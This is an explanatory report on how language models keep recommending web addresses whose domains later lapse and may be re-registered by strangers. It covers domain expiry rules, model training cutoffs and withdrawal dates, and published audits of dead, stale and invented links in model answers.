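# Web addresses that AI models remember after their domains have lapsed

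## Domains, expiry and what a model remembers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text, much of it copied from the web. That text contains many web addresses, and a model can reproduce some of them years later. The addresses may not stay valid that long, because each depends on a domain, a registered name such as example.org that its holder must renew periodically. When a holder stops renewing, the name usually goes back on the market within about three months. Anyone can then register it, including someone who wants to harm visitors, and a user who follows the old address from a model's answer will reach the new holder's site.

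Concern about abandoned domains is older than chatbots. In *Domain-Z* (2016), Lever, Walls and colleagues found that attackers were already re-registering expired domains to exploit the trust left over from their earlier use. Language models now store old addresses too, and these are harder to correct than an outdated link on a web page, because the model itself has to be changed.

### What is in an address, and who controls it

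MDN's *What is a URL?*, a reference page for web developers, explains the parts of a web address. In the made-up address www.example.org/guides/setup.html, www.example.org is the name of the server, and the path, /guides/setup.html, points to one page on that server. The browser puts a scheme in front, normally https, which sets the protocol for the request. A port number sometimes follows the server name. Some addresses continue with parameters after a question mark, or with an anchor after a hash sign. The anchor marks a place within the page, and the browser never sends it to the server.

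The domain name is the only part of a web address that determines who controls the page it opens. The path once matched the location of a file on the server, as MDN explains, but it is now mostly an abstraction that the server's owner can define at will. So whoever controls example.org can put any page at /guides/setup.html, and every old link to that address will open the new page. They also control www.example.org and every other name ending in .example.org.

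The glossary *DNS Terminology* (2024), from the RFC Editor, which publishes the internet's technical standards, defines the parties involved. The registrant is the person or organisation that holds the name. The registry runs the zone containing the name, such as .org, and keeps the database of who holds each name. The registrar sells registrations to the public and passes them to the registry. ICANN's *The Domain Name Registration Process* (2023) adds resellers, who work under a registrar's contract. ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, oversees generic endings such as .com, .org and .net, and has accredited more than two thousand registrars. Fees, transfers and renewals depend on the holder's agreement with the registrar, so two domains with the same ending and expiry date can be handled differently after they expire.

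### From expiry to release

A domain name does not become available to others as soon as it expires. ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* requires registrars to warn the holder of a generic domain about a month before expiry, about a week before, and again within five days afterwards if the holder has neither renewed nor lost the name by then. If the holder's contact email address uses the expiring domain, messages may stop arriving once the domain stops working, so ICANN suggests that holders give a second contact address on a different domain.

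*Echoes of the Past* (Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence for generic domains after expiry: an auto-renew grace period of commonly 30 to 45 days, a redemption period of 30 days, and 5 days of pending deletion. The .com registry has used a 45-day grace period, as set out in ICANN's *com Registry Agreement Appendix 7* (2012). On the day after expiry, the registry automatically renews the name and charges the registrar. The registrar gets a refund if it deletes the name within the grace period, so it has a good reason to do so when its customer has not paid. Deletion starts the redemption period, during which the former holder can have the registrar restore the name. If nobody asks, the name enters pending deletion, when the registry rejects every request to change it, and five days later the registry purges it from the database.

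Suppose that a .com domain expires on 1 March 2026 and the registrar waits as long as it can.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Does the old site work? | Who can get the name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-renew grace (up to 45 days) | 1 March to 15 April | Possibly, until about 7 April | The old holder, by renewing |
| Redemption (30 days) | 15 April to 15 May | No | The old holder, by paying to restore it |
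| Pending deletion (5 days) | 15 to 20 May | No | Nobody |
| Release | 20 May | Only if a new holder sets one up | Anyone |

The date in early April comes from an ICANN rule. The registrar must cut an expired domain off from the DNS, the system that turns names into the numerical addresses of servers, for at least the last eight days in which the holder can still renew it. Until then, the site can look normal.

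This path takes at most 80 days. ICANN lets registrars delete a name at any time after expiry, and a registrar that did so on 1 March would bring the release forward to 5 April. With a grace period of 30 days, the release would fall on 5 May. The name can also change hands without being released. ICANN's *5 Things every Domain Name Registrant should know*, a guide for the public, warns that a registrar may auction an expired name to a third party during the grace period if its terms of service allow this. The effect on a visitor is the same as if the name had been re-registered, but a researcher who counts deletions would miss the sale. This report uses "lapsed domain" to mean one that the holder did not renew and that the registry has released for anyone to register. This excludes names sold at such auctions, although they pose a similar risk.

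Country-code domains follow the rules of their national registries. The UK Domain, the public site of the .uk registry, lists a grace period of 30 days, redemption of 60 and pending deletion of 5, so a .uk name that expired on 1 March 2026 would have become free on 4 June. Nominet's *UK Registry-Registrar Lifecycle Policy* (2026) moves .uk to the pattern of 45, 30 and 5 days from 9 February 2027. In the Netherlands, according to SIDN's *Cancelling your domain name*, cancellation takes effect immediately and is followed by 40 days of quarantine, during which only the former holder can get the name back.

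Drop-catching means re-registering a domain as soon as the registry releases it, often through an automated service. Muzammil and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the gap between release and re-registration was under one second. But they apply the label "dropcaught" more loosely, to any new registration of a previously registered name, whether the name was free for a second or for years. The security company Infoblox appears to use the term in the same way when it attributes almost a fifth of new generic registrations in the first half of 2026 to "dropcatch" domains. "Re-registration" is the better word for this wider sense.

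Buyers want old names partly for their residual trust, meaning the visits, links, software requests and reputation that a domain keeps after its holder changes. Lever and colleagues observed that whoever re-registers a domain inherits this trust automatically. SIDN Labs' *LEMMINGS warns .nl registrants* describes how the new holder can receive mail meant for the former one, and reports that this has happened to the Dutch police and to care providers. Software can also contain dangling references, which are links or dependencies that still point to a name its owner has given up. Security products may trust an old name too, since, as Infoblox points out, one first registered ten years ago may still carry signals of a long and honest history. Muzammil and colleagues note that no standard exists for alerting users when a domain changes hands.

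### Why a model goes on giving the address

A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training software goes through text a small piece at a time and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next piece better. Most sentences could continue in many ways, but a web address has only one correct continuation, so if the same address appears on many pages, the adjustments all push in the same direction. The model may then be able to reproduce the whole address exactly, although the weights contain no list of addresses that anyone could open and edit.

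*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 on web addresses that were repeated within a single training document. The largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), reproduced every address that occurred at least 33 times. The medium model, with 345 million, reproduced half of the addresses, and the smallest, with 117 million, reproduced none. In an easier test, the smallest model reproduced only one address, which occurred 359 times. These models are tiny by present standards, so the threshold of 33 can't be assumed to apply to current systems. Later work has found the same general pattern. *ParaPO* (2025) summarises it as showing that larger models memorise more, that repeated text is memorised more readily, and that factual tasks bring out more memorised text than reasoning tasks do.

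*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports how often three open models reproduce training text when nobody is trying to make them do so. Between 1.8 and 3.1 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and the training corpus, produced a long verbatim match in at least one of ten attempts. Those matches are much longer than a typical web address, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a model recalls an address. The repeat rate is more useful. Prompts that produced a match did so, on average, in four to seven of the ten attempts. Memorised text therefore tends to reappear when a prompt is repeated, and if addresses behave the same way, many users with the same question will get the same old link.

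*Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes training data as a snapshot of the web at one point in time. The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. If a domain changes hands after that date, the registry updates its database, but no mechanism carries the change into the model's weights. A model with a January 2026 cutoff, released that June, could have given out the .com address in the example above from its first day in public, about two weeks after a stranger could have registered the name.

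Even if a domain changes hands before a model's training cutoff, the model may still recommend it. The address stays the same whoever holds the domain, and old pages that recommend it stay online long after it has gone bad, so a newer snapshot of the web may well contain the same recommendation. A model can therefore accurately report what its training text contained and still send a reader to the wrong place. An assistant that searches the web can also find addresses there, but searching does not change the model's weights.

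### Stale, invented and already malicious

Studies of bad links in model output often count three different problems together. A stale address once worked but no longer leads to the original content. An invented address, which most papers call "hallucinated", is one that the model made up and that never existed. A model can also accurately copy an address that already led to a scam or malware when the developer collected the text. These problems have different causes and remedies. Better recall would reduce invented addresses but not stale ones, which the model already recalls correctly.

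Not all stale addresses carry the same risk. Often the site's owner has deleted or moved a page but still holds the domain, so the link fails and outsiders can't make use of it. Li and Gao draw this distinction for files that generated code loads from the web. The four models they studied, from the GPT and Llama families, pointed to missing files on valid domains far more often than to domains open for registration, which were the only ones a stranger could exploit.

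Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, offer the clearest published definitions. They call an address non-resolving if it returns an error or fails to connect. They then look for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. A non-resolving address with an archived copy is stale and one without any copy is hallucinated, so that

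invented addresses = non-resolving addresses − stale addresses.

The test is simple and works at scale, but it depends heavily on the archive. A real page that the Wayback Machine never saved is counted as invented instead of stale. Rao and colleagues call their rates of invented addresses conservative lower bounds, even though they acknowledge in a footnote that missing copies raise the count. Missing copies also mean that the published shares of stale addresses are probably too low. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar archive check but more cautiously describes an address without an archived copy as likely to be invented.

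A more serious gap for this subject is that both studies start by checking whether an address works now. If someone has re-registered a lapsed domain and put up a page at the old path, the address works and the checker records it as live. Rao and colleagues would not class it as stale, because they define stale addresses as non-resolving. Both studies therefore count the most dangerous kind of outdated address as good, and a low rate of dead links is not evidence that few domains have passed to new holders.

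Li and Gao use "domain hallucination" for any domain in generated code that was open for registration, whether it had expired or had never existed. This makes sense for their purpose, since an attacker can register either kind, but it means their rate is not a rate of lapsed domains.

Lapsed addresses are also hard to distinguish from those that were malicious from the start. *Scam2Prompt* (2025), an audit of code written by four production models, found many scam addresses, including some missing from the scam databases the researchers used. Such a site may already have been a scam when the developer collected the training text, or it may have had an honest owner then and become a scam later. Researchers can often tell which from the domain's registration history, but not from the address alone.

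### Five conditions for harm

A stale address in a model's answer does no harm by itself. Harm requires all of the following:

1. Recall: the model gives a real address from its training text.
2. Lapse: the holder has failed to renew the domain and the registry has released it.
3. Re-registration: someone else has registered it.
4. Misuse: the new holder uses it against visitors, for example with a fake login page or an altered piece of software.
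5. Visit: a person or an agent follows the address before a blocklist stops them.

An agent here is an AI system that takes actions itself, such as opening pages or running code. A blocklist is a list of harmful addresses that browsers, networks or tools refuse to open. Harm requires every condition to hold. For example, a lapsed domain that nobody has re-registered produces an error message, and a new holder may be a business that liked the name.

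For a single answer from a model, the chance of harm is a product:

P(harm) = P(recall) × P(lapse) × P(re-registration) × P(misuse) × P(visit),

where each factor after the first is the probability given that all the earlier conditions hold. That qualification matters a good deal, because most published figures are not conditional in this way. A study of the domain market gives the share of all expired domains that find a new holder. What the formula needs is that share among the expired domains that models recall, and those are an unusual group. Models recall addresses that many pages repeat. A name with many links pointing to it still draws visitors, so a buyer has more reason to want it, and the general rate of re-registration is probably too low for this group. The rate of lapse may err in the opposite direction, since an organisation with a widely cited site is more likely to keep paying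 for it.

Multiplying rates from separate studies would therefore give a number with an unknown error in either direction. Evidence on a single condition is still useful, because the product of the rates can't exceed any one of them. If an audit finds lapsed domains in some share of a model's answers, such domains can cause harm in at most that share of those answers. The actual share depends on what the domains' new holders do and how quickly someone notices.

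## How long the gap between training and use lasts

A domain can lapse at any time after someone publishes its address, and a model that has learned the address will keep giving it. The longer the model stays in use, the more domains come up for renewal. A first estimate of the gap is the time from the training cutoff to the day the developer withdraws the model. Developers publish both dates, although on different pages, and they sometimes change the withdrawal date.

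### Cutoff, release and withdrawal

OpenAI's *GPT-5* page gives the model's cutoff as 30 September 2024. The model's dated identifier points to a release on 7 August 2025, and OpenAI will shut it down on 11 December 2026. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of August 2025, AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 4.5* gives the publication date, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives the retirement date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives all three dates for a newer model. Google's *Gemini deprecations* gives the release date of Gemini 2.5 Flash. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) lists the cutoff Google declared for that model and the dates for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, both taken from developers' statements.

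Where a developer names only a month, the gaps below run from its last day. All are rounded to whole months.

| Model | Training cutoff | Release | Withdrawal | Cutoff to release | Cutoff to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | August 2024 | 5 April 2025 | None | 7 months | No end; 27 months by December 2026 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 30 September 2024 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 10 months | 26 months |
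| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | January 2025 | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 5 months | 22 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | August 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 22 January 2027 | 3 months | 17 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | Not before 1 September 2027 | 2 months | At least 14 months |

At release, the youngest of these models was already two months behind the web, and GPT-5 was ten months behind. GPT-6 Astra, another model from 2026, has a cutoff of 30 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Amazon's cloud business launched it on 8 September 2026 and will keep it until at least 8 September 2027, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* page. The gap since the cutoff was therefore about four months at launch and will be at least 16 months at withdrawal.

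Older models that remain on sale have longer gaps. OpenAI declared a cutoff of October 2023 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and will shut that version down on 14 January 2027, more than 39 months after the cutoff.

Announced withdrawal dates are best read as the earliest possible ones. Google first gave "earliest June 2026" for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google Cloud, which sells the same models to businesses, later listed a date no earlier than 16 October. On 18 September Google limited the 2.5 models to people who had already used them, but said it had not deprecated them and would serve them "until further notice". According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a site that republishes such announcements, Google gave notice on 2 November that it would send every request for Gemini 2.5 Flash to a newer model from 1 December, more than five months after the first date.

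Withdrawal can also be incomplete. Anthropic's published withdrawal dates cover the platforms it runs, while Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service set their own. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity that keeps a model running after its shutdown date. Addresses that a model has already written remain after it is withdrawn. If GPT-5 wrote a web address into a company's installation guide in 2025, the address will still be there after 11 December 2026.

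Open-weight models have no withdrawal date. Meta published the weights of Llama 4 Scout for download, so people can run their copies for as long as they like. Even if Meta releases a successor, it cannot recall those copies or update what they contain.

### Text older than the cutoff

Most of the text in a model's training data is older than the cutoff. The age of the text matters for web addresses because a domain can lapse at any time after a page mentioning it goes online, including years before the cutoff.

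Anthropic publishes the date each model's training data ends and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Fable 5.1, both fall in June 2026. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025 and the data ends in July 2025, so the last five months of the data are thinly covered.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured the difference directly in *Dated Data*. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They gave the opening of each version to a set of open models and recorded the perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Low perplexity means the text closely resembles what the model saw in training. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's *effective cutoff* for Wikipedia.

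Three models trained only on the Pile, an open training collection, had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the collection's Wikipedia copy. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023 and web crawls up to January 2023, but the model best fitted Wikipedia articles as they stood in mid-2019, almost four years earlier. The researchers found that over 80 per cent of the Wikipedia documents in its training data were versions from before 2023.

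"Dated Data" identifies two reasons why a model's knowledge can be older than its stated cutoff date. First, a new crawl of the web contains a lot of old material. A crawl from 2023, for example, includes Wikipedia text dating back to 2016. Second, deduplication software misses near-copies, such as two documents that differ only in their spacing or citation numbers. One collection, FalconRW, excluded Wikipedia's own site, but models trained on it still matched Wikipedia as it was around January 2020, because other websites carry copies of the articles.

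If Wikipedia's editors replaced a link to a lapsed domain in early 2023, most copies of the article in a collection like RedPajama would still contain the old address, and a model is more likely to memorise text it sees repeatedly. Developers can counter this by repeating newer text. The Pile includes its Wikipedia copy three times, and when Cheng and colleagues tested a model trained on a version without the repeats, the model's effective cutoff was earlier.

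The effect depends on the kind of text. In a second test, with New York Times articles, perplexity began to rise in early 2020, when the models' web crawls ended. A news article usually exists in one version, so the training data contains few outdated copies of it. Pages that people revise and others copy, such as software documentation and lists of resources, are more like Wikipedia, and they probably contain many web addresses. But Cheng and colleagues did not test web addresses, and their models date from before 2025.

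Pęzik and colleagues covered newer models with a different method. They had a language model draw about 8,400 candidate questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025, checked these by hand, and kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. They put the questions to each model, arranged the scores by date, and used a statistical procedure to find the points at which the quality of the answers dropped sharply. xAI's Grok 4 dropped in November 2024, the month that xAI had declared as its cutoff, and the last drop for Claude Sonnet 4 came one month before its declared date. Other models fell short by more:

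| Model | Declared cutoff | Last sharp drop | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | March 2024 | 5 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | June 2024 | 7 months |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI, open-weight) | July 2024 | September 2023 | 10 months |

Counting from the measured date, the gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash grows from 22 months to about 29.

However, a drop in correct answers does not prove that later text is missing from the training data. Developers train many models to decline questions about recent events, and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99 per cent of the questions about the period after its last drop. It may still have learned from pages from that period, including the addresses on them.

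The earlier drops are harder to interpret. Many models show two drops, and at least eleven models from nine developers have their first in the same eight days of February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the two drops may correspond to separate stages of training, but nine developers are unlikely to have ended a training stage at nearly the same time. A shared source of web text or a change in the mix of questions seems more likely.

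Asking a model for its training cutoff can't replace these measurements. GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, two years before the measured drop and almost three years before the cutoff OpenAI declared.

### Estimating how many domains lapse

Suppose that holders renew their domains once a year and that a share r of them does so each time. After one renewal date a share r of the domains is still with the original holders, after two dates r × r, and after n dates rⁿ. The share that has lapsed is therefore

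1 − rⁿ.

The calculation below takes n from the gaps above, rounded down to whole renewal dates. Between GPT-5's cutoff and its shutdown, every domain on a yearly term reaches at least two renewal dates, and about a fifth reach three. The values of r are assumptions, chosen to show how strongly the answer depends on them. The last row adds four years, roughly the age of RedPajama's typical Wikipedia text at its cutoff, to GPT-5's two.

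| Renewal dates (n) | Example | r = 70% | r = 80% | r = 90% | r = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 at its earliest withdrawal | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | GPT-5 at shutdown | 51% | 36% | 19% | 2% |
| 3 | GPT-4o at shutdown | 66% | 49% | 27% | 3% |
| 6 | GPT-5, for text four years older than the cutoff | 88% | 74% | 47% | 6% |

The result depends far more on the value of r than on the choice of model. Counts of broken links can't provide that value, because a page can disappear while its domain stays registered. A registry's average renewal rate would be closer to what the formula needs, but it would probably still give too high a figure for the domains that models remember.

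One reason is that the formula overstates the loss whenever some domains are consistently more likely to be renewed than others. The domains least likely to be renewed tend to lapse first, so the renewal rate is higher among those that remain. Suppose half of all domains have a renewal rate of 99 per cent and the other half 61 per cent. The average is 80 per cent, for which the formula gives 49 per cent lapsed after three renewal dates. Calculating the two halves separately gives 40 per cent.

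The other reason is that holders of widely cited domains, which models tend to remember, probably renew more often than average. But a conference, a political campaign or a start-up can collect thousands of links in a year and then have no further use for its domain, while the links stay online. The formula can't show how common such domains are among the addresses that models give, so finding out requires audits of actual answers.

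Some smaller errors also push the estimate up. Holders can pay for several years at once, which leaves fewer renewal dates than the formula assumes. Some names that holders give up are auctioned and never count as lapsed. A .com name can take up to 80 days after expiry to be released, so some domains that expired in the last weeks of a model's service would not yet be available to anyone else.

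## Dead addresses in model answers

To learn how often models give out lapsed domains, researchers have to collect addresses from actual answers and test each one. Two audits come closest to this. Li and Gao tested the addresses in code that models wrote, and Rao and colleagues tested the links that AI research assistants gave as sources. Both teams counted broken addresses of every kind, so lapsed domains are only part of their totals.

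### Addresses in generated code

Li and Gao wrote a program that imitates developers asking a chatbot for help. It turned each of 104,782 coding questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, into four prompts. Another 20,010 prompts asked for configuration files for GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests code automatically. The program sent all 439,138 prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3.1, one of them customised by Perplexity. Li and Gao do not mention any web search, so the addresses in the answers probably came from the models' weights.

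The program then requested each address in the answers. If no server responded, it checked with a domain seller whether the name was available to register or buy, and counted available names as "hallucinated" domains. A 404 ("not found") error meant that the domain worked but the file was missing. For missing pages on GitHub, a site where developers publish code, the program also checked whether the account existed.

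| Item in the generated code | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Plugins for GitHub Actions that do not exist | 70.29% | 95.95% |
| Packages (bundles of reusable code) that do not exist | 33.01% | 52.77% |
| Files missing from a working domain | 13.33% | 23.27% |
| GitHub accounts that do not exist | 5.83% | 18.04% |
| Domains open for registration or purchase | 1.67% | 3.35% |

Domains have by far the lowest rate. Even so, between one in 60 and one in 30 of the domains in the code were available for anyone to buy on the day of the test. The rate also changed with the wording of the prompts. For Llama-3.1-8b, it was 0.32 per cent with one set of prompts and 4.58 per cent with another. The higher figure is hard to interpret because Li and Gao describe collecting only package names from the answers to the second set.

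Li and Gao did not look up archived pages or registration histories, which could have separated the invented domains from the lapsed ones. However, their comparison of the models suggests that most were invented. On average, the four models had only 0.70 per cent of these domains in common, close to the 0.62 per cent for packages that do not exist. A lapsed domain that many old pages mention should turn up in the answers of several models, since they learned from much of the same web. The rate of lapsed domains that nobody had re-registered was therefore probably well below 3.35 per cent.

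At least one domain, which GPT-4o-mini referred to, had certainly expired and was for sale. It was once associated with a JavaScript package that still had 433 downloads a week. Li and Gao warn that a buyer could immediately capture the traffic the domain still receives. The download figure does not measure that traffic, because the downloads come from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, and would continue unchanged whoever held the domain. But it shows that people still use the software, and some of them may visit its old site or load files from it.

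Missing files on working domains were at least four times as common as domains for sale. Li and Gao attributed the missing files to owners removing them, but without an archive check, the models may have invented some of the paths.

GitHub account names work much like domains. If a model's code points to an account that does not exist, whoever registers that name can publish code at the address. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest rate of nonexistent accounts, perhaps only because it mentioned few accounts, and Llama-3.1-8b had the highest. Again, the figures do not separate deleted accounts from invented ones. A smaller test examined a closer equivalent of a lapsed domain. When the owner of a GitHub Actions plugin renames the account, GitHub forwards requests from the old name, which others may then be able to register. Between 0.37 and 0.64 per cent of the plugins the models recommended had moved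 in this way, but all the old names were still in use, so nobody could have taken them over.

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them several times. The results are evidence that models can give out domains that are for sale, but they are a poor estimate of how often current models do so.

### Links that assistants cite

Rao and colleagues separated stale links from invented ones. They took their first set of links from DRBench, a benchmark of 100 research questions in Chinese and English whose makers had already collected answers from 23 systems. The study analysed ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which could search the web. Two were deep research agents, which search in many steps and write a long report. Rao and colleagues excluded three other systems because the pattern of their links suggested that they had not really searched.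 Excluding them made sense for a study of web citations, but it removed the systems most likely to have cited from memory.

The researchers counted a link as dead if it returned an error or did not connect. They did not count the error code 403, "forbidden", which many sites send to automated visitors. They then looked for an archived copy of each dead link in the Wayback Machine, and classed the link as stale if they found one and as invented if they did not. The last column below is calculated from their rates.

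| System | Links | Dead | Invented | Stale | Stale share of dead links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% | 62% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% | 61% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0% |
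| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Google's research agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% | 28% |

The links in the table add up to 23,269. The paper's abstract gives 53,090 for the ten systems, but its appendix gives that number as the total "across all models", so it probably covers all the systems in DRBench. The rates are based on the 23,269 links in the table.

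About 3,000 of the links were dead, and about 1,000 of those were stale. The two research agents accounted for more than four fifths of the stale links, mainly because they gave so many links overall. Google's agent averaged 113 links per question, of which about six (5.2 per cent) were stale. OpenAI's agent averaged 41, of which nearly three were stale.

Rao and colleagues interpret stale links as a sign that a system did search, using an index that still listed pages that had disappeared. On that reading, the 65 per cent for OpenAI's agent reflects its search index more than the model's memory. They could not inspect the systems to confirm this, and the text of an answer does not show whether the model copied an address from a search result or recalled it. The answers were also some months old when the researchers tested the links, so some pages may have disappeared in between.

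The zeros for the four GPT systems are harder to explain. Rao and colleagues suggest that these systems generated addresses without basing them on search results. But a model that recalls addresses from old text should produce some that once worked, and none of the roughly 109 dead links had an archived copy. The archive lookup may instead have failed for these systems in particular, for example because their addresses carried extra parameters that the archived copies lacked.

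For their second set of links, the researchers asked three models the 2,177 questions in ExpertQA, a collection written by experts in 32 fields. Two of the models were newer than any in the first set. The researchers tested 168,021 links, taken from the record of sources that each company's search tool returned with the answer. The share of dead links was 4.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 9.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate varied by subject, with 4.0 per cent in mathematics and 17.4 per cent in medicine. These rates measure how often the search tools list dead pages, not what the models remember.

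Newer systems with web search cite fewer dead links. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports and tested whether the cited pages opened. For the 11 commercial models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, between 94.1 and 100 per cent of the pages opened. Two open models did worse, with 83.9 per cent for OpenAI's OSS-120B and 80.8 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. The test was stricter than Rao's because it counted blocked pages as failures, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure rate of 5.9 per cent was still less than a third of the rate for Google's earlier agent. This comparison is rough because the questions and search software differed. Onweller and colleagues did not check archives, so they can't say which of the failed links were stale.

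### Links that search did not supply

A better way to isolate a model's memory is to compare the links in an answer with the results of the search that preceded it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* does this with conversations donated by users of four chatbots. If a cited link was not among the search results, the researchers attributed it to the model's own knowledge, though they acknowledge that this is approximate because they could not see inside the models.

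| Chatbot and origin of the link | Links | Stale | Invented | Could not be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, search results | 159,580 | 1.61% | 2.00% | 10.41% |
| ChatGPT, memory | 8,930 | 0.76% | 0.97% | 9.46% |
| Claude, search results | 5,409 | 1.42% | 1.11% | 9.08% |
| Claude, memory | 259 | 6.56% | 3.09% | 11.20% |

Grok supplied only seven links from memory. DeepSeek's records attach links only to search results, so they can't show any.

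ChatGPT's links from memory were stale less than half as often as its links from search, partly because Wikipedia dominates them and its domain is unlikely to lapse. Claude's links from memory were spread over a wide range of sites, including many company sites, and were stale about 4.6 times as often as its links from search. Claude's rate for links from memory is based on 17 stale links, and sampling error alone leaves a range of about 4 to 10 per cent. Still, the contrast between the two models suggests that the risk depends less on whether a model cites from memory than on which sites it cites when it does.

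These figures cover only answers for which the chatbot had searched. In the ChatGPT data, that was 42,273 of 690,754 answers, or about 6 per cent. The researchers did not test links in the rest. Their laboratory test of newer models also left out answers written without a search. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of 1,000 prompts, and the eight links it added to those answers from memory all worked. The researchers did not count any links in the other 860 answers.

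Evidence on answers written without search is older or covers other subjects. Rao and colleagues summarise a 2025 study of medical references by Kevin Wu and colleagues, in which only 40 to 70 per cent of the links from models without web access worked. Few of the failed links had archived copies, so Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had made up those links. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tests five frontier models from 2026, but it covers package names. It lists 2,282 invented names, 104 of which all five models produced. Neither study measures how many domains in the models' answers had lapsed.

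### What the checks miss

A checking program can get quite different results from a lapsed domain, depending on what has happened to the domain since it lapsed. The table compares three stages of a lapsed domain with the harmless case where the owner has only deleted a page.

| What has happened | Li and Gao | Rao and colleagues | *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* |
|---|---|---|---|
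| The owner keeps the domain but has deleted the page | Missing file | Stale, if archived | Stale, if archived |
| The domain has lapsed and nobody has re-registered it | "Hallucinated" domain | Stale, if archived | Unknown |
| Someone has re-registered it, with no page at the old path | Missing file | Stale, if archived | Stale, if archived |
| Someone has re-registered it and put a page at the old path | Working | Working | Working |

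All three checks pass the last case, which is the blind spot described earlier. They also treat the third case like the first, although in one of them a stranger holds the domain and could add a page at any time. Li and Gao say that attackers cannot exploit a missing file on a valid domain, but that is true only if the original owner still holds the domain.

Even the simplest case, a lapsed domain that nobody has re-registered, has no standard category. No server answers at such a domain, so a request fails without an HTTP error code. *Characterizing Web Search* and urlhealth, a link checker that Rao and colleagues released, both label failed connections "unknown", as they do sites that block automated visitors. Rao and colleagues also tested urlhealth as a way for models to correct their own links. It looks for an archived copy only after a 404, so it doesn't look for one for these domains.

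The tool's results do allow a rough ceiling for this case. Of 29,384 links from the ExpertQA answers, urlhealth marked 5,898 as unknown, and 12.1 per cent of those were failed connections. The researchers reopened a sample of 65 failed connections in a full browser and found 47.7 per cent of them dead. Applied to the whole set, this gives

5,898 × 0.121 × 0.477 ≈ 340 links,

or about 1.2 per cent of the total. Any lapsed domain that nobody had re-registered would be among these 340, along with servers that were down for other reasons. The links came from search tools, so the ceiling does not apply to addresses that a model recalls. It also excludes every domain that already has a new holder.

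Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, fetched 10,307 addresses in October 2026 and examined those that returned the code 200, which means success. According to automatic labels, 20.9 per cent of the successful page requests did not deliver the page's main content. Most of these failures had nothing to do with a change of domain holder. For example, some pages needed a browser to load their text, and some sites required proof that the visitor was human. Parked domains and placeholder pages, which often follow a lapse, made up only 27 of 4,560 successful responses.

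Zhang also fetched 4,795 sources cited in the original ExpertQA answers, which date from 2023. Of these, 11.8 per cent returned an error code. Roughly 200 more loaded successfully but showed an error message, a different page or a parked domain, which brought the share of dead links to 16.0 per cent. It is unknown how many of those 200 were on domains with new holders, because sites also send visitors to their own home page when a page has gone.

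In a separate test, Zhang requested random paths that could not exist, and 13.1 per cent of the sites that responded returned the success code anyway. An invented path on such a site appears to work, so audits that rely on these codes undercount invented links. Someone who re-registers a lapsed domain can set up its server in the same way, so that every old link to the domain appears to work.

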